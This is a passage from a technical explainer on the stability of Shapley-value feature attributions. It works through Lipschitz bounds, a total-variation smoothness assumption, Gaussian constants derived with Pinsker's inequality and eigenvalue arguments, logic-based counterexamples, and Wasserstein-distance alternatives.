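*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* uses the same inequality to bound the error from fitting the wrong model of dependence between features.

### The bound for the conditional version

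Let $p(u \mid x_S)$ be the density of the unobserved features given $x_S$. The difference between the two conditional values is

$$v_x(S) - v_{x'}(S) = \int f(x_S, u)\, p(u \mid x_S)\, du - \int f(x'_S, u)\, p(u \mid x'_S)\, du.$$

Both the model's input and the density change, which makes the difference hard to bound directly. Lin and colleagues subtract and add the mixed term $\int f(x'_S, u)\, p(u \mid x_S)\, du$, which has the new observed values but the old density. The difference then splits into two parts:

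$$\int \bigl[f(x_S, u) - f(x'_S, u)\bigr]\, p(u \mid x_S)\, du \;+\; \int f(x'_S, u)\,\bigl[p(u \mid x_S) - p(u \mid x'_S)\bigr]\, du.$$

In the first part only the model's input changes, so the argument for the marginal version applies and the part is at most $L\,\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2$. In the second part only the density changes. If the model's output never exceeds $B$ in absolute value, that part is at most $2B$ times the total variation distance. Together they give Lemma 2:

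$$|v_x(S) - v_{x'}(S)| \le L\,\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2 + 2B\, d_{TV}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_S),\, p(\cdot \mid x'_S)\bigr).$$

The mixed term combines the new observed values with unobserved values drawn conditional on the old observed ones. These combinations may never occur in the data, so this proof also needs $f$ to be smooth outside the data's support, even though conditional values themselves use only realistic inputs.

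The second term is larger than it needs to be. For any constant $c$, the integral of $c\,[p(u \mid x_S) - p(u \mid x'_S)]$ is zero because both densities integrate to 1, so replacing $f$ with $f - c$ in the second part doesn't change it. The best $c$ is the midpoint of the model's output range. If $R$ is the largest output minus the smallest, then $|f - c| \le R/2$, and $R/2$ can replace $B$. Lin and colleagues set $B = 1$ for classifiers, which makes the second term $2\,d_{TV}$, but probabilities have $R = 1$, so $d_{TV}$ is enough. One would expect $B$ to be replaceable, since adding 100 to every prediction raises $B$ by about 100 and changes no attribution.

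In the debt example, suppose the model ignores income and predicts default probabilities of 5, 10 and 30 per cent for low, medium and high debt. Its conditional average is 11.5 per cent at an income of 30,000 and 13 per cent at 31,000, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The bound on this difference is 20 points with $B = 1$, 10 points with $R = 1$, and 2.5 points with $R$ set to the model's actual range of 25 points.

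### The smoothness assumption in full

Lemma 2 does not yet make $v(S)$ stable, because the total variation distance could be large even when $x_S$ and $x'_S$ are close. Lin and colleagues rule this out by assumption. They require a single finite constant $M$ such that, for every subset $S$ and every pair of observed values $x_S$ and $x'_S$,

$$d_{TV}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_S),\, p(\cdot \mid x'_S)\bigr) \le M\,\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2.$$

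Substituting this into Lemma 2 gives Lemma 3: the conditional $v(S)$ has Lipschitz constant $L + 2BM$ for every $S$. Using the half-range in place of $B$ gives $L + RM$, which is $L + M$ for a model that predicts probabilities.

The assumption is strong because it must hold for every subset of features. The subset whose conditional distribution changes fastest determines $M$, so one tightly linked pair of features worsens the bound for all the others. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, too many to check individually from data. The assumption also covers observed values in regions with hardly any data. Lin and colleagues state it for all real values, although nothing determines the conditional distribution outside the support. If both inputs lie in the support, as they assume for every input they explain, the inequality only needs to hold for pairs of values there.

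The smoothness assumption is in one respect weaker than it seems, because it restricts only pairs of $x_S$ values that are less than $1/M$ apart. Total variation never exceeds 1, so pairs farther apart satisfy the assumption automatically. A finite $M$ also makes the conditional distribution vary continuously with $x_S$, and this continuity determines $v(S)$ uniquely on the support.

### From the value function to the attributions

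Let $K_v$ be the Lipschitz constant of the value function, which is $L$ for the baseline and marginal versions and $L + 2BM$ for the conditional one. The distance between $x_S$ and $x'_S$ is at most the distance between $x$ and $x'$, so when the input moves by $\delta = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$, every $v(S)$ changes by at most $K_v\delta$.

The attribution of feature $i$ is a weighted average of differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Each difference changes by at most $2K_v\delta$, in the worst case because one term rises while the other falls. The weights sum to 1, so $\phi_i$ also changes by at most $2K_v\delta$. There are $d$ attributions, so the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most $\sqrt{d\,(2K_v\delta)^2} = 2\sqrt d\,K_v\delta$. This gives Theorem 1:

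$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt d\; K_v\; \lVert x - x' \rVert_2, \qquad K_v = \begin{cases} L & \text{baseline or marginal} \\ L + 2BM & \text{conditional.} \end{cases}$$

For the four-feature logistic model with coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$, $L$ is about 1.48 and the marginal constant is $2 \times 2 \times 1.48 \approx 5.9$. Moving the input by 0.1 can change the marginal attributions by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.59. If $M$ were 0.5, the conditional limit would be 0.99, or 0.79 with the half-range. These guarantees are weak because the attributions divide up a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

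Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, had already proved the factor $2\sqrt d\,L$ for SHAP with removed features set to zero. They also showed that when a model is smooth for most pairs of nearby data points, the explanations are similar for most pairs. However, inputs with features set to zero may look nothing like the data. Their theorem allows for this with a higher failure rate, but gives no general bound on the increase.

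#### Why three methods share the factor

Theorem 1 also covers two alternatives to the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value averages the same differences but gives every subset equal weight. Leave-one-out uses only the difference between the full prediction and the value with feature $i$ removed. In all three methods, the weights on the differences for each feature sum to 1, and the proof uses nothing else about them.

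But the methods differ greatly in another measure, the spectral norm of the map from the $2^d$ values of $v$ to the $d$ attributions. This norm is the largest possible ratio of the change in the attributions to the change in the values, with both changes measured by Euclidean length.

| Method | Factor in Theorem 1 | Spectral norm | Spectral norm at $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $2\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 3.32 |
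| Shapley | $2\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 0.45 |
| Banzhaf | $2\sqrt d$ | $2^{1-d/2}$ | 0.06 |

Scattered changes in $v$ tend to cancel when a method averages over many subsets, which is why Shapley and Banzhaf have small norms. Leave-one-out depends on only $d + 1$ values, so it does not benefit from this cancellation. However, Lemmas 1 and 3 limit only the largest change in any single $v(S)$. The changes could all reach that limit, with the signs that distort a given attribution most, and averaging does not protect against that.

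For the Banzhaf value, the spectral norm gives a better bound than Theorem 1. If each of the $2^d$ values of $v$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean length of the change in $v$ is at most $2^{d/2}\varepsilon$. Multiplying by the spectral norm, $2^{1-d/2}$, shows that the Euclidean length of the change in the attributions is at most $2\varepsilon$, so the factor is 2 for any number of features. The same calculation for the Shapley value improves on Theorem 1's factor of $2\sqrt d$ only up to six features.

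#### How to read the bound

The bound can be much larger than the true constant. For a linear model, the marginal attribution of feature $i$ is $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so the true constant is the largest $|b_i|$. This is at most $L$, whereas Theorem 1 gives $2\sqrt d\,L$.

The larger constant for the conditional version also does not prove that its attributions are less stable, because an upper bound only limits how far they can move. Lin and colleagues write that the conditional approach trades robustness to input changes for informativeness, though it is more robust to changes in the model. But in a linear model with coefficients $(10, -9)$ and two standardized Gaussian features with correlation 0.99, moving the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 1.1)$ changes the marginal attributions from $(10, -9)$ to $(11, -9.9)$, a distance of 1.35, while the conditional attributions move by about 0.07. The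 conditional attributions are stable here even though Theorem 1 gives no bound for them, since this model has no finite $B$.

Theorem 1 compares exact values of $v(S)$, but software usually estimates them from random draws. Lin and colleagues show that $2B^2\ln(2/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$ draws put one estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For a classifier with $B = 1$, keeping the error within 0.01 with 95 per cent probability takes about 74,000 draws, or about 18,000 if the half-range replaces $B$. This error does not shrink as two inputs approach each other, so even identical applicants can receive slightly different attributions. In the marginal version, using the same draws for every applicant prevents this, because the proof of Lemma 1 then applies to the sample average.

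Attributing a prediction to groups of features also tightens the bound, because the number of groups replaces $d$. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Lin and colleagues attribute its classification to 49 square patches instead of individual pixels, which reduces the factor from 56 to 14.

Practitioners can also make attributions more stable by lowering $L$. Lin and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and on data about 4,898 white wines with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and so tends to lower $L$. As the penalty grew, the same input perturbations changed the Shapley attributions less, and on the wine data this held for baseline, marginal and conditional removal. The pattern also appeared when they compared attributions by correlation, which ignores overall size, so it was not merely a result of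 smaller weights shrinking all the attributions. Test accuracy hardly changed on either data set, though strong weight decay reduced it for a larger network trained on photographs.

### Where the assumption holds and where it fails

If the features are independent, the total variation distance is always 0, so $M = 0$ and the conditional bound equals the marginal one. Conversely, if $M = 0$ for every subset, the features are independent. Correlated Gaussian features have a finite $M$ unless one feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

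Features that take only whole-number values satisfy the assumption with $M = 1$, however strongly they depend on one another, because distinct values are at least 1 apart and total variation distance is at most 1. The guarantee is of little use here, since no two distinct inputs are close.

For continuous features, the assumption fails most simply when one feature copies another, so that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For any two distinct values $a$ and $a'$, the event $X_2 = a$ has probability 1 given $X_1 = a$ and probability 0 given $X_1 = a'$, so the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions is 1. If $a$ and $a'$ are 0.001 apart, $M$ must be at least 1,000, and the required $M$ grows without limit as they move closer, so no finite $M$ works. The same happens whenever one continuous feature is an exact function of others, as body mass index is of height and weight.

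Lin and colleagues attribute the infinite constant for perfectly correlated features to a loose inequality in their derivation. A sharper inequality would not make the constant finite, because the distance is actually 1.

The attributions themselves are stable in this example. Observing either feature reveals the other, so $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{2\})$ and $v(D)$ all equal $f(x_1, x_1)$, and each feature receives half the difference between the prediction and its mean. When the input moves along the line $x_2 = x_1$, the attributions change by at most $L/\sqrt2$ times the distance. This constant is smaller than the one Theorem 1 gives even for the marginal version. Total variation measures how much of the probability has moved, which here is all of it, but not how far, which is only 0.001. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability has moved, and leads to weaker conditions that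 cover copied features.

When the assumption fails, the attributions can jump. Suppose a lender grants larger loans to applicants with incomes of 30,000 or more. As a result, 20 per cent of applicants just below that income have high debt, compared with 60 per cent of those at or just above it. The model ignores income and predicts a default probability of 10 per cent for low debt and 40 per cent for high debt. Then $v(\{\text{income}\})$ is 16 per cent just below the threshold and 28 per cent at or just above it. Compare two applicants with the same debt and incomes of 29,999 and 30,000. The other three values of $v$ are the same for both, so the conditional attribution of income is 6 percentage points higher for the second applicant and that of debt is 6 points lower. The marginal version attributes zero to income for both applicants.

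The model in this example is smooth, so the jump comes entirely from the data. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) similarly concludes that SHAP can meet the conditions for the paper's own reliability metric only if the model is smooth, the estimation procedure is stable and the data distribution is regular enough, for instance with continuous conditional densities.

### Stable attributions can still mislead

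Stability is measured by comparing explanations with one another, so it cannot show that any of them is informative. For example, a method that assigned zero to every feature for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-authors have built a series of examples in which they consider SHAP scores misleading. Their standard comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their observed values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) counts scores as misleading unless the irrelevant features are exactly those with a score of zero.

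The example that bears most directly on Theorem 1 comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. It has two features between 0 and 2 and a parameter that sets the size of the effect. With the parameter at 1/4, and with $t = \max(x_2 - 1, 0)$, one can write the model as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 + (x_1 - 1)(1 + 7t) & \text{if } x_1 \le 1 \\ 1 + (x_1 - 1)(2 - t) & \text{if } x_1 \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

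At $x_1 = 1$ the prediction is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. For the input $(1, 1)$, feature 1 is therefore sufficient on its own and feature 2 is irrelevant, yet SHAP assigns more importance to feature 2 than to feature 1.

| Observed features | $v$ at the input $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |
| Attributions $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ | $(0, 0.25)$ |

Feature 1 raises the expected prediction by 0.25 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 when it comes second, so the two effects cancel. Feature 2 raises it by 0.5 when it comes first and adds nothing when it comes second.

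These scores use the conditional expectation and assume that the features are independent and uniformly distributed. The marginal and conditional value functions are therefore identical, so correlation does not explain the misleading scores, and switching value functions would not change them. Theorem 1 applies in full because $M = 0$ and the model has a finite Lipschitz constant of about 10.6. The theorem guarantees that inputs close enough to $(1, 1)$ receive nearly the same misleading scores. Létoffé and colleagues add that similar examples exist among infinitely differentiable models, so requiring more smoothness would not solve the problem.

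How damaging this is depends on what a reader takes the scores to mean. The 0.25 for feature 2 can reasonably be taken to mean that someone who learns only that $x_2 = 1$ should expect a higher prediction, because the lowest predictions occur at larger values of $x_2$. Shapley attribution averages over the possible values of the other features, whereas relevance concerns what holds for all of those values, so the two need not agree.

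Constructed examples cannot show how often this happens. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease from symptoms and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the first tree (19.7 per cent) and 82 of the 486 possible inputs to the second (16.8 per cent). These percentages count every possible input equally, and the scores again assume a uniform distribution, so the share among real patients could be higher or lower.

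To fix this, the 2026 paper proposes a value function that is 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 otherwise. At $(1, 1)$ it gives the scores $(1, 0)$, which agree with relevance, but its scores are not stable. For numerical predictions, sufficiency requires a tolerance, the largest change in the output that still counts as no change. With a tolerance of 0.2 and $x_2$ fixed at 1, the scores stay at $(1, 0)$ as $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.2. Just above 1.2, feature 1 is no longer sufficient, and the scores jump to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A value function that takes only the values 0 and 1 can produce only finitely many different scores, so unless the scores are constant, they must jump somewhere, however smooth the model and the data are.

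## The smoothness constant for Gaussian features

Theorem 1 needs a value for $M$, which nobody can compute when the conditional distributions are unknown. Gaussian features are an exception. If their covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues show in their Example 1 that the smoothness assumption holds with

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}.$$

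Here $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For a symmetric matrix $Q$, they are the largest and smallest values of $v^\top Q v$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1. The formula requires $\Sigma$ to be invertible. Its main advantage is that it covers all $2^d$ subsets of features using only two eigenvalues of one $d \times d$ matrix.

### The proof of Example 1

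Let $\delta = x_S - x'_S$ be the change in the observed features. By the Gaussian conditioning formula, the conditional mean of the unobserved features shifts by $A\delta$, where $A$ is the matrix of regression coefficients, and their conditional covariance $C = \Sigma_{\bar S \mid S}$ stays the same. We therefore need to bound the total variation distance between two Gaussians with equal covariance whose means differ by $A\delta$.

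Lin and colleagues do this through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of two densities:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \int p(u)\,\log\frac{p(u)}{p'(u)}\,du.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose there is one unobserved feature, with conditional means $m$ and $m'$ and standard deviation $s$. The log ratio is then $\bigl[(u-m')^2 - (u-m)^2\bigr]/(2s^2)$. When $u$ comes from $P$, the average of $(u-m)^2$ is $s^2$ and the average of $(u-m')^2$ is $s^2 + (m-m')^2$, so the divergence is $(m-m')^2/(2s^2)$. With several unobserved features, the same calculation gives

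$$D_{KL} = \tfrac12\,(A\delta)^\top C^{-1}(A\delta) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top Q\,\delta, \qquad Q = A^\top C^{-1} A.$$

Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on total variation. For any two distributions,

$$d_{TV}(P, P') \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P')}.$$

Pinsker's own constant was weaker. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, which uses the same inequality to compare models of dependence, credits this version to Csiszár, Kullback and Kemperman. For Gaussian features it gives

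$$d_{TV} \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\delta^\top Q\,\delta} \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(Q)}\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

This is already a smoothness bound for the subset $S$, but $Q$ is different for every subset. To find a constant that works for all of them, Lin and colleagues use the formula for inverting a matrix in blocks. It shows that the block of $\Sigma^{-1}$ belonging to the observed features is

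$$(\Sigma^{-1})_{SS} = (\Sigma_{SS})^{-1} + Q.$$

So $Q$ is the difference between inverting the whole matrix before taking the block and taking the block before inverting it. Weyl's inequality states that $\lambda_{\max}(U + V) \ge \lambda_{\min}(U) + \lambda_{\max}(V)$ for symmetric matrices $U$ and $V$. With $U = (\Sigma_{SS})^{-1}$ and $V = Q$, it gives

$$\lambda_{\max}(Q) \le \lambda_{\max}\bigl((\Sigma^{-1})_{SS}\bigr) - \lambda_{\min}\bigl((\Sigma_{SS})^{-1}\bigr).$$

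The largest eigenvalue of a block is at most that of the whole matrix, because restricting to the block only removes candidate vectors $v$. The first term on the right is therefore at most $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})$. For the same reason, the subtracted term, which equals $1/\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{SS})$, is at least $1/\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma) = \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})$. Substituting both bounds gives the formula for $M$.

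### Values for correlated features

Two standardized features with correlation $\rho > 0$ have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues $1 + \rho$ and $1 - \rho$. The eigenvalues of its inverse are $1/(1+\rho)$ and $1/(1-\rho)$, so

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\rho} - \frac{1}{1+\rho}} = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

This is 0.58 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.54 at $\rho = 0.9$. For a negative correlation, $|\rho|$ replaces $\rho$.

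Adding more features with the same correlation hardly changes the result. If every pair of $d$ standardized features has correlation $\rho$, the formula gives

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\rho} - \frac{1}{1+(d-1)\rho}},$$

which is always below $1/(2\sqrt{1-\rho})$. At $\rho = 0.8$, $M$ is 1.05 for two features and 1.07 for three, and it stays below 1.12 for any number.

For a classifier with $B = 1$, the term $2BM$ in Theorem 1 is 1.15 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 3.08 at $\rho = 0.9$. The four-feature logistic model with coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ has $L \approx 1.48$, so at $\rho = 0.9$ most of the bound would come from the data distribution.

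### The exact distance

For Gaussians with equal covariance, there is no need for Pinsker's inequality, because the total variation distance has an exact formula. Let

$$\Delta = \sqrt{(A\delta)^\top C^{-1}(A\delta)} = \sqrt{\delta^\top Q\,\delta}$$

be the distance between the means, scaled by the conditional covariance. With one unobserved feature, $\Delta$ is the number of conditional standard deviations by which the mean moves.

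Multiplying both variables by $C^{-1/2}$ turns them into Gaussians with unit variance in every direction and means $\Delta$ apart. This leaves the distance between the distributions unchanged, because the multiplication is reversible. The two distributions now differ only along the line joining their means, so the problem reduces to comparing $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ with $\mathcal{N}(\Delta,1)$. Their densities cross halfway between the means, and the event that best separates them is "below $\Delta/2$". It has probability $\Phi(\Delta/2)$ under one distribution and $1 - \Phi(\Delta/2)$ under the other, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Hence

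$$d_{TV} = 2\,\Phi(\Delta/2) - 1.$$

*The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) quotes an equivalent formula, which requires the covariances to be equal. No closed formula is known for Gaussians in general, but *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) gives algorithms that compute the distance to any chosen relative accuracy.

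The exact distance rises fastest at $\Delta = 0$, where its slope is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$, and levels off towards 1 as $\Delta$ grows. The smallest valid constant for a subset is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(Q)/(2\pi)}$. For two standardized features, $\Delta = |\rho\delta|/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which gives the values in the table.

| $\rho$ | Exact constant | Pinsker without the eigenvalue step | Published formula |
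|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 | 2.80 | 3.51 | 4.99 |
| 0.999 | 8.91 | 11.17 | 15.81 |

#### What Pinsker's inequality costs

For Gaussians with equal covariance, Pinsker's bound is $\Delta/2$, while the exact distance is about $0.40\,\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is small. Using the bound therefore makes the constant too large by a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$, whatever the correlation or the number of features.

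This loss is specific to Gaussians. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that no smaller constant in Pinsker's inequality works for all distributions. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time are 0.05 apart in total variation, and Pinsker's bound is 0.05004.

*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's bound gives no information once the KL divergence reaches 2, since total variation never exceeds 1. For these Gaussians, that happens at a shift of $\Delta = 2$, where the exact distance is only 0.68. The paper gives an alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality $d_{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D_{KL}}}$, which always stays below 1 and equals 0.93 at this point. However, it doesn't help with $M$, which depends on small shifts, because there it gives about $0.71\,\Delta$, which is worse than Pinsker's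 bound.

Differentiating the conditional density avoids the KL divergence altogether. *The Blessings of Multiple Treatments and Outcomes in Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) takes this route for two Gaussian variables and shows that a finite constant exists, without working out its value. Completing the calculation for standardized features gives

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{|\rho|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} \cdot \mathbb{E}|Z| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{|\rho|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

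where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. This is the exact constant in the table.

#### What the eigenvalue step costs

The larger loss usually comes from replacing $Q$ with eigenvalues of the whole matrix. At $\rho = 0.5$, the two parts of $Q$ are $(\Sigma^{-1})_{SS} = 1.33$ and $(\Sigma_{SS})^{-1} = 1$, which differ by 0.33. The proof replaces 1.33 with the larger value 2 and 1 with the smaller value 0.67. The difference is then 1.33, four times the true value, so its square root doubles.

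The eigenvalue step multiplies the two-feature constant by $\sqrt{2/\rho}$. This factor is about 1.5 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 4.5 at $\rho = 0.1$, so the published formula is least accurate for weakly correlated features, where the conditional version is in fact very stable.

The same two eigenvalues can give a much better bound. The argument is not in Lin and colleagues' paper, but it is short. Let $a$ and $b$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Every eigenvalue $\lambda$ lies between them, so $(\lambda - a)(b - \lambda) \ge 0$, which rearranges to $\lambda + ab/\lambda \le a + b$. It follows that, for every vector $v$ of length 1,

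$$v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v + ab\;v^\top\Sigma v \le a + b.$$

Now choose $v$ to be zero outside $S$, and let $w = v^\top\Sigma v$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $v^\top(\Sigma_{SS})^{-1}v \ge 1/w$, where $v$ now stands for its entries in $S$. Subtracting this from the bound on $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ gives

$$v^\top Q\,v \le a + b - ab\,w - \frac1w \le a + b - 2\sqrt{ab} = \bigl(\sqrt b - \sqrt a\bigr)^2.$$

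Combined with the exact distance, this shows that the smoothness assumption holds with

$$M = \frac{\sqrt b - \sqrt a}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For two standardized features, the bound is 0.24 at $\rho = 0.5$, where the exact value is 0.23, and 0.97 at $\rho = 0.9$, where the exact value is 0.82. The bound is exact for some covariance matrices, so no formula that uses only $a$ and $b$ can improve on it.

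### Independent features with unequal variances

Independent features have $M = 0$, but the published formula gives zero only if they also have equal variances. With variances 1 and 1/4, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are 1 and 4, and the formula gives $\tfrac12\sqrt3 \approx 0.87$.

Eigenvalues alone cannot show whether features are independent. The covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & 0.375 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}$$

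also has eigenvalues 1 and 1/4, but its two features have correlation 0.6 and an exact constant of 0.38. Any formula based only on eigenvalues has to give the same answer for both data sets, so it can't be zero for the independent one. The sharper formula has the same defect and gives 0.40 for both.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation at the end of their proof and note that standardizing the features removes it, since independent standardized features have $\Sigma = I$. The constant then measures change per standard deviation, so $L$ and the distance between inputs must use the same units. Dividing the standardized constant by the smallest feature standard deviation gives a valid constant in the original units, which is still zero for independent features.

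### Features that are only approximately Gaussian

In real data, the spread of the unobserved features often changes with the observed ones. Debts may vary more among high earners, for instance. For one unobserved feature whose conditional distribution is still Gaussian, Devroye and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term for the change in variance:

$$d_{TV} \le \frac{|m - m'|}{2s} + \frac{3\,|s^2 - s'^2|}{2s^2},$$

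where $s$ is the larger of the two standard deviations. When the variances are equal, this reduces to Pinsker's bound. The extra term can be far too large, and they say they did not try to optimize the constants. If the mean stays fixed and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, the bound is 0.26, but the exact distance is about 0.05.

$M$ can be finite even when the variance changes. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes that a Gaussian with mean zero and a smoothly varying standard deviation satisfies a similar Lipschitz condition, as long as the standard deviation stays above a positive minimum. Explicit constants also exist for some non-Gaussian data. *The Blessings of Multiple Treatments and Outcomes in Treatment Effect Estimation* considers three variables between 0 and 1 whose joint density is proportional to $e^g$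 for a bounded function $g$. If $g$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit change in any variable, then $e^{2\ell} - 1$ is a valid constant when one variable is observed. For $\ell = 0.5$, this is about 1.72.

Gaussian dependence between features does not by itself guarantee a finite $M$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each uniform between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian copula joins them, making $\Phi^{-1}(x_1)$ and $\Phi^{-1}(x_2)$ jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.5. The transformation of $x_2$ is reversible, so the exact formula still gives the distance between its conditional distributions. If $x_1$ moves from 0.5 to 0.501, the distance is about 0.0006, or 0.58 per unit of $x_1$. If $x_1$ moves from 0.001 to 0.002, the distance is 0.049, or 49 per unit. The rate grows without limit as $x_1$ approaches 0, because $\Phi^{-1}$ becomes infinitely steep there, so no finite $M$ exists. The correlation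 is only moderate, and a Gaussian test with the same correlation would have an $M$ of 0.23.

### Why the constant diverges

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the published $M$ grows without limit. Lin and colleagues attribute this to looseness in Pinsker's inequality, but they do not compare the bound with the exact distance.

The exact constant for two standardized features is $0.40\,\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which also grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. Pinsker's inequality gives a constant 1.25 times larger at every correlation, so avoiding the inequality would reduce $M$ by only a fifth. The published formula, which also includes the eigenvalue step, is only about $\sqrt\pi \approx 1.77$ times the exact constant when $\rho$ is close to 1.

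The choice of distance causes this, because total variation depends on the shift in the mean relative to the conditional standard deviation, $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which shrinks to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1. The table shows how the distribution of $x_2$ changes when $x_1$ moves by 0.1.

| $\rho$ | Shift in the mean of $x_2$ | Conditional standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
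| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.866 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.436 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a copied feature. In every row, the mean of $x_2$ shifts by at most 0.1, which can change a smooth model's average prediction only slightly.

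## Weaker assumptions that also give stability

A distance that depends on how far probability moves can guarantee stability for smooth models even when features copy one another.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other:

$$W(P, P') = \inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert U - U' \rVert_2.$$

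Here $U$ has distribution $P$, $U'$ has distribution $P'$, and the infimum is over all joint distributions of $U$ and $U'$, called couplings. Each coupling works like a plan for moving probability from $P$ to $P'$.

For point masses at $a$ and $a'$ there is only one transport plan, so the Wasserstein distance is $|a - a'|$. It shrinks to zero as the points approach each other, while the total variation distance stays at 1 as long as $a \neq a'$.

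In the earlier debt example, raising the income from 30,000 to 31,000 lowers the share of applicants with low debt by 10 percentage points and raises the shares with medium and high debt by 5 points each. Suppose the three debt levels are 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. The plan with the smallest average distance moves 5 per cent of the probability from low to medium, a distance of 5,000, and 5 per cent from low to high, a distance of 15,000. The average distance is $250 + 750 = 1{,}000$. No plan can have a smaller average, because the mean debt rises by 1,000.

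The corresponding smoothness assumption requires a finite constant $K$ such that, for every subset $S$ and all observed values in the support,

$$W\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_S),\, p(\cdot \mid x'_S)\bigr) \le K\,\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2.$$

The debt example needs $K \ge 1$. Two features that copy each other have $K = 1$, although no finite $M$ exists for them.

If the unobserved features stay within a region of diameter $D$, then $W \le D\,d_{TV}$, because a transport plan can leave the probability that the two distributions share in place and move the rest by at most $D$. A finite $M$ then implies $K \le DM$, so the Wasserstein assumption is weaker. *Statistical Inference in Causal Partial Identification with Smooth Densities* (2026) bounds $K$ in a similar way for variables between 0 and 1, using the steepest slope of their joint density. Its proof first bounds total variation, so it does not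 extend to copied features.

For unbounded features, a finite $M$ does not guarantee a finite $K$. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is 0 with probability $1 - x_1$ and otherwise comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. Moving $x_1$ by 0.01 changes the distribution of $x_2$ by 0.01 in total variation, but the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is infinite.

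### Stability for Lipschitz models

The stability result for Wasserstein distance comes from stochastic optimization, the study of decisions with uncertain outcomes. In *Lipschitz continuity of expected value under decision-dependent uncertainty with moving support*, Cotrina, Flores and colleagues (2025) consider a decision-maker who chooses $x$ and then faces a random outcome $y$ whose distribution depends on $x$. For example, $x$ could be the price a company sets and $y$ a competitor's unpredictable response. The paper examines when a small change in $x$ causes only a small change in the expected cost.

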